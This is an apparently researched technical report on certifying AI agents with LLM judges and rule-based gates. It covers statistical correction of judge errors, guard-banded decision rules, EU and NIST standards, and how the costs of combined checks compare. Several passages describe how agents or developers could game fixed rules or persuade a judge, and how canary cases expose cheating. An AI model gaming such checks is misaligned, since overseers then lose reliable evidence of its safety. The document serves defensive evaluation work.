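The comparison with experts is the most valuable part. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges and likewise concluded that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled conversations are unsafe, and a judge catches 10 of them and passes every safe one. It agrees with the labels 96% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.32.

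Kappa still isn't the figure an auditor needs because, like a reliability coefficient, it depends on the mix of cases. If half the conversations in the set were unsafe, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.20, even though it would still catch 20% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flag none.

Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice deteriorating scores without immediate human review. This works if only one model changes, but it fails if the models share a mistake, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong. The method, as Lagonsin describes it, also does not include comparing the judge's input with the original record. A judge could therefore score a step consistently five times even though the step was blank in its input each time.

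### When the provider withdraws the judge

Once a provider withdraws a judge model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the model's verdicts. An auditor can still read the stored outputs and look up the evidence cited in them. Running a newer judge on the stored inputs won't settle a dispute, because the two judges may differ in harshness, as the two versions of Claude Opus did in Guo's experiment.

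A team that learns its judge model will be withdrawn should run the old and new judges on the same labelled conversations while both are available, and keep both sets of results. A team that needs to reproduce verdicts years later could instead choose a model with downloadable weights and archive it with its software, even if a commercial model is somewhat more accurate. Human labels on a random sample of conversations are the safest record, because an auditor can dispute them without running any model.

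The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that it is a mistake to treat a one-time certification of a judge as permanent, and calls for fresh human judgments in every cycle. Collecting them would be expensive for an agent that changes every few weeks, but the alternative is to trust error rates measured on conversations that no longer resemble the current ones.

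### Deciding near a limit

Certification usually turns a measurement into a pass or a fail by comparing it with a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), OIML's edition of the guide JCGM 106, explains how to do this when the measurement is uncertain. The chance of a false pass is called the consumer's risk, because the consumer usually bears the consequences, and the chance of a false block is called the producer's risk.

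Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. An item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being over it. The certifier can move the pass mark away from the limit, by a distance called the guard band, to reduce either the risk of passing an item that exceeds the limit or the risk of failing one that meets it. Reducing one risk increases the other.

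Police use a guard band above the speed limit to avoid false accusations. In the guide's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of about 107 km/h. For a safety certificate, the greater worry is a false pass, so the guard band belongs inside the limit.

Suppose a certificate allows at most 5% unsafe responses. The laboratory sends the model 1,000 prompts, and its judge marks 40 responses, or 4.0%, as unsafe. Assume for now that all the judge's verdicts are right. The standard error from the choice of prompts is:

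√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.62 percentage points

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.0 + 1.645 × 0.62, or 5.02%. The model therefore fails a guarded rule that requires this bound to be at or below 5%, but earns the certificate under simple acceptance. With 39 unsafe responses, the bound would be 4.91% and the model would pass under both rules.

The table shows how often each rule would certify models with different true rates:

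| True unsafe rate | Certified under simple acceptance | Certified under the guarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 4% | 95% | 48% |
| 5% | 54% | 6% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.2% |

The guarded rule nearly eliminates false passes, but it also rejects about half of the models whose true rate is 4%. Increasing the number of prompts to roughly 3,500 would let these models pass about nine times in ten.

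The standard error of 0.62 points covers only the choice of prompts. A second laboratory using another judge that the scheme accepts might get a different result from the same responses. If such differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the combined standard error is √(0.62² + 0.5²), or 0.80, and the upper bound rises to 5.3%. Repeating the test in one laboratory with one judge would not reveal this extra error. A certificate that makes a claim about the model therefore needs the reproducibility figure, which includes it.

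Laboratories estimate such errors by testing samples whose contents they know. In another of the guide's examples, a banned steroid has a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples, finds that its measurements vary by 0.20, and treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 or more. An AI laboratory could do something similar by mixing responses it already knows to be safe or unsafe into each batch.

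### Choosing the rule before the test

The 4.0% result can receive three different verdicts under rules that ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes. ILAC is the international association for accrediting laboratories. Its rules use the expanded uncertainty, which here is two standard errors, or 1.24 points:

| Rule | Pass mark | Verdict on 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
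| Simple acceptance, if the expanded uncertainty is under a third of the limit | 5.0% | Pass |
| Guard band of 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty | just under 4.0% | Fail |
| Four verdicts, with a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty | about 3.8% | Conditional pass |

The condition in the first row matters because simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains why. Without a cap on uncertainty, a laboratory could test 50 prompts, find two unsafe responses and certify the model at an unsafe-response rate of 4.0%, although the upper bound on that rate would be above 8%.

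A producer who could choose the decision rule after seeing the result would choose the one that favored its product. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, prevents this by requiring the laboratory to agree on the rule with its customer, unless the specification already contains one. The report must state which results the verdict covers, which requirements the item meets and which rule the laboratory applied. The laboratory must also document the rule's risk of false passes and false blocks.

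According to ILAC's guidance, whoever receives the verdict specifies the rule and so takes the risk. That makes sense for a factory that pays to have its own gauges calibrated. With an AI certificate, the developer pays for the test, but people who never saw the rule bear most of the harm from a false pass. The certification scheme or the regulator should therefore set the rule for everyone.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

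OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected its result for every known significant systematic error. A guard band covers the remaining random error, so it does not compensate for a judge that regularly misses unsafe responses.

The share of responses that a judge flags depends on its catch rate for unsafe responses and its false-alarm rate for safe ones:

share flagged = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

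Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the laboratory's judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The corrected estimate is (4.0 − 1.0) / (80 − 1), or 3.8%, which is close to the uncorrected 4.0% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If 38 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, the judge misses about 8 of them and wrongly flags about 10 safe ones. The same formula raises the upper bound from 5.02% to 5.1%, so the guarded rule still blocks the certificate.

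Suppose the laboratory uses a text pattern that catches 40% of unsafe responses and never raises a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 5.0% then has a measured rate of 2.0%, with an upper bound of 2.7%, and passes easily. Even a model with a true rate of 9% would have an average measured rate of 3.6% and probably pass. Any laboratory that ran the same pattern on the same responses would get the same figure, and more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Dividing by the catch rate corrects the measured rate to 5.0% and the upper bound to 6.8%, so the model fails.

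The 5.1% bound assumes the laboratory knows the judge's error rates exactly, but the correction relies on estimating them from labeled responses. If the laboratory used 200 unsafe and 200 safe responses, the bound would be about 5.7%. Increasing the safe responses to 1,000 would lower it to 5.3%. Labels on safe responses matter because most responses are safe, so a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide a limited number of labels between the two groups to get the shortest confidence interval.

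With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the product study, one collection had only three labelled examples of invented items, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects but the judge reported none, so the formula gave an estimate of zero or less. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result is unstable when a judge can barely distinguish the two groups, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

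Modelling a judge's error rates can work well if the judge is reasonable. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from NUS AICET, a research centre in Singapore, reports that doing this for each judge with five labelled collections reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 judges.

A certifier can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on each model's responses, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes. If a new model words its unsafe responses differently and the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, a measured unsafe rate of 4.0% means a true rate of 5.1%, but a certifier still using the old catch rate would calculate 3.8%. Schwinn and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy can differ between models, so each certified model needs at least some labels of its own.

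### What current schemes require

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screened job applicants would. For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need independent approval under other laws.

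The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment as the reasons.

The Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, and to declare their systems' accuracy. It sets no maximum error rate for a judge that scores those tests, and no rule for deciding results close to a threshold. Two providers could therefore declare the same accuracy even if one's judge misses a much larger share of failures than the other's.

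Harmonised standards could supply these details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, in July. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

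EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. Good management makes a company more likely to keep the records an auditor needs, but it doesn't show that a model judge's verdicts are right. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee responsible for the AI standards has published 18 documents and is working on another 35.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to the theory of testing. It requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU that works on measuring advanced AI. NAAIMES itself advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and to examine the grader's bias and calibration.

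A representative sample contains few failures. If 5% of responses are unsafe, 200 labelled responses will include about 10 unsafe ones. If a judge catches 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a measured unsafe rate of 4.0% could mean a true rate of about 3% to 7%. Evaluators need to label extra unsafe responses to narrow this range.

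NAAIMES also leaves out most of what a safety certificate would cover. Its guidance is mainly about testing capabilities. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents, and how a model tends to behave, although it says many of its practices suit agents too. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for deciding whether 4.0% is low enough.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far issued voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated tests of language models. NIST AI 800-3 presents statistical models for the uncertainty in test scores and demonstrates them on three benchmarks that have answer keys, so the demonstration does not cover errors from a judge misapplying a policy. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation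 Framework* (2026) describes a further NIST draft, released in August, to help organisations design their own assessments.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a certificate. It grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" by the share of their responses that an automated evaluator marks as unsafe. Most grades compare a model with reference systems, so an evaluator that is equally harsh to every model has a limited effect on them. But if the evaluator is harsher to some models than to others, it could change a model's grade. Messing's three judges differed in overall harshness and also disagreed about particular AILuminate responses. To compare two models with adjacent grades, a buyer would need to know the evaluator's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each.

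## Choosing and combining checks

Once the shop's team knows how often each check misses unsafe builds and how often it blocks safe ones, it can compare gates by how much harm their mistakes cause. The comparison should include gates that use both checks, because their mistakes often cause less harm overall than those of either check alone.

### Expected cost

Suppose 5% of builds are unsafe. The rule misses 40% of unsafe builds and blocks 2% of safe ones, while the judge misses 15% and blocks 10%. Of every 100 builds, the rule lets through 2 unsafe builds and blocks 1.9 safe ones, while the judge lets through 0.75 and blocks 9.5. If a false block counts as one unit of harm and a false pass as C units, the total harm is 2C + 1.9 for the rule and 0.75C + 9.5 for the judge. The judge's total is lower than the rule's if a false pass is more than about 6.1 times as harmful as a false block.

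The team could also block any build that fails either check. If the checks err independently, this gate lets through only 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% of unsafe builds, but it blocks 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% of safe ones. Blocking only builds that fail both checks would miss 49% of unsafe builds but block just 0.2% of safe ones.

| The gate blocks a build if | False passes per 100 builds | False blocks per 100 builds | Cost | Cheapest when C is |
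|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks fail it | 2.45 | 0.2 | 2.45C + 0.2 | below 3.8 |
| The rule fails it | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2C + 1.9 | 3.8 to 5.5 |
| Either check fails it | 0.30 | 11.2 | 0.3C + 11.2 | above 5.5 |
| The judge fails it | 0.75 | 9.5 | 0.75C + 9.5 | never |

If a false block costs the shop $200 in delay and a false pass costs $2,000 in refunds and complaints, C is 10. Blocking a build when either check flags it then costs 14.2 units per 100 builds, compared with 17.0 for the judge alone and 21.9 for the rule alone.

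The break-even points rise as unsafe builds become rarer. If only 1% of builds were unsafe, the team should require both checks to fail before blocking a build until C reached about 20, and should block when either check fails only if C were above about 29. The break-even points also depend on uncertain estimates. If the rule's 40% miss rate came from 20 misses in 50 unsafe builds, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 55%, and the value of C above which blocking on either check is better than using the rule alone could be anywhere from 4.0 to 8.3. A team that puts C at 50 can ignore this uncertainty because 50 is well above that range. The judge's error rates also depend on its pass mark. A stricter mark, like a guard band, reduces false passes but increases false blocks.

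### When the checks share errors

The cheapest design changes if the two checks tend to miss the same builds. With false alarms still independent, the results are:

| Unsafe builds that both checks miss | Cheapest gate as C rises |
|---|---|
| 6% (independent misses) | Both fail it, up to 3.8; rule alone, up to 5.5; then either fails it |
| 10% | Both fail it, up to 6.2; judge alone, up to 6.8; then either fails it |
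| 15% (the rule misses everything the judge misses) | Both fail it, up to 7.4; then judge alone |

In the last row, the rule catches nothing that the judge misses, so giving the rule a veto adds false blocks without improving safety. Shared false alarms favour giving the rule a veto. If the judge also blocked every safe build that the rule blocks, blocking a build only when both checks fail it would never give the lowest overall loss.

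Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks miss the same actions, using 560 dangerous actions that a gate should block. A set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of them and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. A judge from another company shared about as many misses with the other judges, so adding a different kind of check seems more useful than adding a second judge.

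The result is encouraging for the shop, but Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent, and a planned statistical test did not show that they are. The project had tuned or patched its rules on most of these actions, and nobody was trying to get past both checks at once. On risky commands collected by another research team, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible.

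Low overlap also doesn't make a check good. Of the 560 actions, 87 came from a collection about cloud systems and similar areas that the rules did not cover, and the rules missed 52.9% of those. Adding patterns for cloud systems cut the rules' overall miss rate, but the new patterns caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. The team should therefore count the unsafe builds that get past the whole gate, because the checks' separate miss rates don't measure this.

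Yang also found that the count depends on how a researcher treats a verdict of "review". One judge gave that verdict on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if sending an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is fair only if a person reviews those actions before they run.

### A rule with a veto and a judge that advises

*AgentTrustCI* describes the most cautious way to combine the checks. Its fixed checks cover the tools and parameters the agent used, then whether the tool results support the answer, and finally the order of calls. A recording is rejected at the first failure, and the engineer gets a reason code. Checking one recording takes about three millionths of a second, so the checks can run on every commit.

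The judge would run as a separate stage, perhaps on a schedule, and check for faults that text patterns miss, such as an invented fact in unfamiliar words. The team would log its cost, its timeouts and its agreement with people on each type of fault. They would send timeouts and malformed replies to a person, and a rule's rejection would stand while someone investigated the judge's objection. All of this is a proposal, as *AgentTrustCI* contains no working model judge. The paper calls for teams to validate these measures before they use a judge as a release gate.

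An advisory judge reduces false passes only if somebody acts on its warnings before the release. Otherwise, only the rule can block a release, and the cost is 2C + 1.9. In the prompt-rewriting loops that Wahi describes, the judge is more than advisory because it can block a change that the fixed checks accept. This is the gate that blocks on either check, and at C = 10 it saves the shop 7.7 units per 100 builds compared with an advisory judge whose warnings are ignored.

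If a rule's rejections are final, no other check can reverse a wrong one. In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, a single gate could stop an action, so an advisory judge that detected a wrong block could only have flagged it for investigation. The team should measure a rule's precision before giving it a veto.

### A cheap filter, then a judge, then a person

Running the cheapest check first saves money. In one of Wahi's runs, a fixed check cost almost nothing, a judge's review used thousands of tokens, and rerunning the test suite used about 45 million. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* gives similar advice for live systems. Fixed checks that run within a few milliseconds screen each reply before the user sees it, and most judges run afterwards. A slow judge may still be able to run before the reply goes out if it reviews only borderline cases.

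Which builds go to the judge matters more than which check runs first. If the judge reads only the builds that the rule fails, it reads about 5 in 100. It can clear false alarms but can't find anything the rule missed, so the gate lets through 49% of unsafe builds. If the judge reads only the builds that the rule passes, the gate lets through 6% of unsafe builds, but the judge reads about 95 in 100. A team that adds a filter mainly to save on judge calls may end up with the first arrangement without realising how much it misses.

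A better filter sends uncertain cases to a model judge. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had a model write 80 small programs that score replies, and kept the most accurate ones. When the programs disagreed or were close to a tie, a judge decided. The programs alone picked the preferred reply 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the strongest judge, GPT-5. With a small model as the judge, accuracy usually peaked when the programs sent it 32% to 42% of cases, and the combination then did better than the small model alone.

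The rule can also stay in place while a judge checks for what it missed. In *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier report from the project whose rules Yang tested, a judge could add an objection only when it was confident. This cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. The gain should be larger where the rules are weaker, for example on attacks that mostly depended on intent, where the rules were right 48.1% of the time and the judges about 84%.

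Human review is expensive, so the shop might send a reviewer only the builds on which the rule and the judge disagree. In the worked example, they disagree on about 13 builds in 100, of which about 2 are unsafe. If the reviewer is always right and a review costs half as much as a false block, the total cost is 0.3C + 6.8. This is lower than the cost of any of the four automatic gates when C exceeds about 3.1.

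Real reviewers make mistakes, and five in six of these disagreements involve safe builds. A reviewer could easily get used to approving them, as engineers at Google did with flaky tests. If the reviewer approves everything, the gate blocks only builds that both checks fail, and again misses 49% of unsafe builds. The team can guard against this by occasionally slipping a known unsafe build into the queue.

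### Splitting the rubric

Another design gives each requirement to the kind of check that suits it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has 600 tasks in which an agent receives conflicting reports from other agents, such as a claim that a broken deployment is healthy. Code decides 34.9% of the 3,284 scored checks, and a judge decides the rest from written criteria. The judge answers three times, and the majority answer counts. All three answers agreed 97.5% of the time.

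An agent passes a task only if it passes every required check, so small errors add up. Each task has 3.6 written criteria on average, so a judge that wrongly failed 2% of criteria would fail about 7% of sound attempts if its errors were independent. Two other models regraded the work and mostly agreed with the judge, but Lai and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

They based their main diagnoses on the code checks alone, which limited the damage from any judge errors. For example, they found that even the best models failed more than 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock. Separating code checks from judge scores in the rubric lets readers see which conclusions would still hold if the judge were wrong, which a combined score would hide.

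*Think Before You Act* (2026) applies a similar split to single actions. Before deployment, a model turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions and rules for combining the answers. When the agent proposes an action, code uses the tool records to answer the questions it can. A judge answers the questions that depend on the conversation and gives a probability for each answer, so that the check acts only on confident ones.

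For a return at the shop, code could check the delivery date and the items, and the judge could answer only whether the customer agreed to return those items. This question is easier to label and test than "Did the agent follow the returns policy?", and the engineer can tell from a failure what to fix. Some requirements might be missing from both the code checks and the judge's questions, so a person who knows the policy should compare them with it clause by clause.

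### Turning a judge's findings into rules

When the judge keeps finding the same fault, the team can write a rule for it. Suppose the judge often flags replies that promise a refund "within 24 hours", when the shop takes five days. A rule that blocks this phrase takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and an auditor can see exactly what it tests. But the rule misses the same false promise in other words, such as "you'll have the money tomorrow".

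*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a different field, grading search results. A model wrote three short programs for each search topic, and the programs graded every document. On three collections of short passages, the programs agreed with trained assessors about as well as a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge did. On two collections of long documents, they agreed less well than the judge, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 versus 0.48 on one and 0.51 versus 0.68 on the other.

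The programs often missed paraphrases. For the query "what is cold bridging", all three searched for phrases such as "thermal bridge". One passage explained how heat crosses a wall but used none of those phrases. The programs gave it the lowest grade, while the judge graded it correctly.

Showing the program writer 16 labelled passages for a topic raised alpha by 0.10 to 0.17 on the short passages, and more than half of that gain came from the first four. The researchers also tried four ways of correcting the programs from their labelled errors, but none improved agreement on new passages. The shop therefore shouldn't expect to fix a rule by adding a pattern for each passage it misses.

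A repair can also make something else worse. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove the bonus their programs gave to lists and headings. Added formatting then changed 14% of verdicts, down from 23%, but the formatted reply's win rate rose from 49% to 53%. An engineer can see such a bonus in the code and remove it, but a developer can also read the rules and tune a system to satisfy them. Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not test it.

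*TellOnce* (2026), a method for teaching coding agents lasting rules from users' corrections, tests each new check on examples written by a model. The examples comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it. A second model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the check goes live only if these labels match the expected answers and the check gets every example right. Since models both write and label the examples, the test could miss a misreading of the rule that they share. The shop should test its new rule on real conversations labeled by humans, and keep running the judge on a sample of what the rule passes.

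### Who should have the final say

Wahi's case for never giving a judge final authority is strongest when another system is trying to get the judge's approval, because persuasive wording can't change the result of a program that counts edits. The judge also sees only the text of a proposed change, which can't show how the change will behave. Fixed checks can also expose unforeseen methods of cheating. For example, Wahi plants "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

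Checks that rely only on rules may certify the wrong thing. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that accepted any disclosure mentioning a conflict would be "certifying compliance no one assessed". The mistake would also stay hidden, because the program would never send the question to a model judge or a person.

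Language models don't reliably separate requirements that a fixed procedure can settle from those that need judgement. Rhodes had four models classify 231 conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable by a fixed procedure, while Llama 3.1 classed 145 that way. GPT-4o was less strict on an AI agent's own operating rules, where it classed 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable. A newer reasoning model did so for 92%. These percentages are rough because there were only 24 such conditions and the reference labels for the real rules came from a model. The disagreement between the models doesn't depend on those labels.

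Rhodes therefore tests the finished check instead of trusting the classification. The check must read only records that the agent can't alter. Its verdict must respond to changes in the records' content but not to rewording. The shop's database rule might pass these tests without checking for confirmation, so the team also has to compare the rule with the whole policy.

Even Wahi uses a model judge for some questions. For example, two instructions can contain the same numerical limit, one taken from a professional standard and the other derived from the test cases that failed. Only the first is sound, because the second is fitted to the tests, but no program can distinguish them by their wording.

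Wahi's principle works best as a limit on what a judge may approve. If the judge is the only check that reads the conversation and it can't block builds, nothing enforces the confirmation requirement. The shop should let the judge block builds on questions that the rule can't settle, and let only a person overturn the rule. If the judge misses an unconfirmed return, nothing else will stop it, so the judge effectively has the final say on that requirement and the shop has to measure how often it is wrong.

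These conditions favour one kind of check or the other:

| Condition | Favours a deterministic check | Favours a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decidability from state | The proposed action and trustworthy records settle the question | The answer depends on meaning, such as whether a customer agreed |
| Cost of a false pass | Low compared with a false block, or the rule misses very little | High, and the judge catches cases that the rule misses |
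| Time available | Milliseconds, as with a check on every action | Seconds or minutes, or only a few borderline cases to read |
| Pressure to game the check | Strong, and the rule reads facts that the agent can't alter | Weak, or the only available rule is a text pattern that is easy to satisfy |
| Need for outside review | An auditor must be able to reproduce the verdict years later | An auditor will accept stored evidence and measured error rates |
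| Availability of labels | Few labels, but experts can state the exact condition | Enough labelled safe and unsafe cases to measure both error rates, and to repeat this when the model changes |
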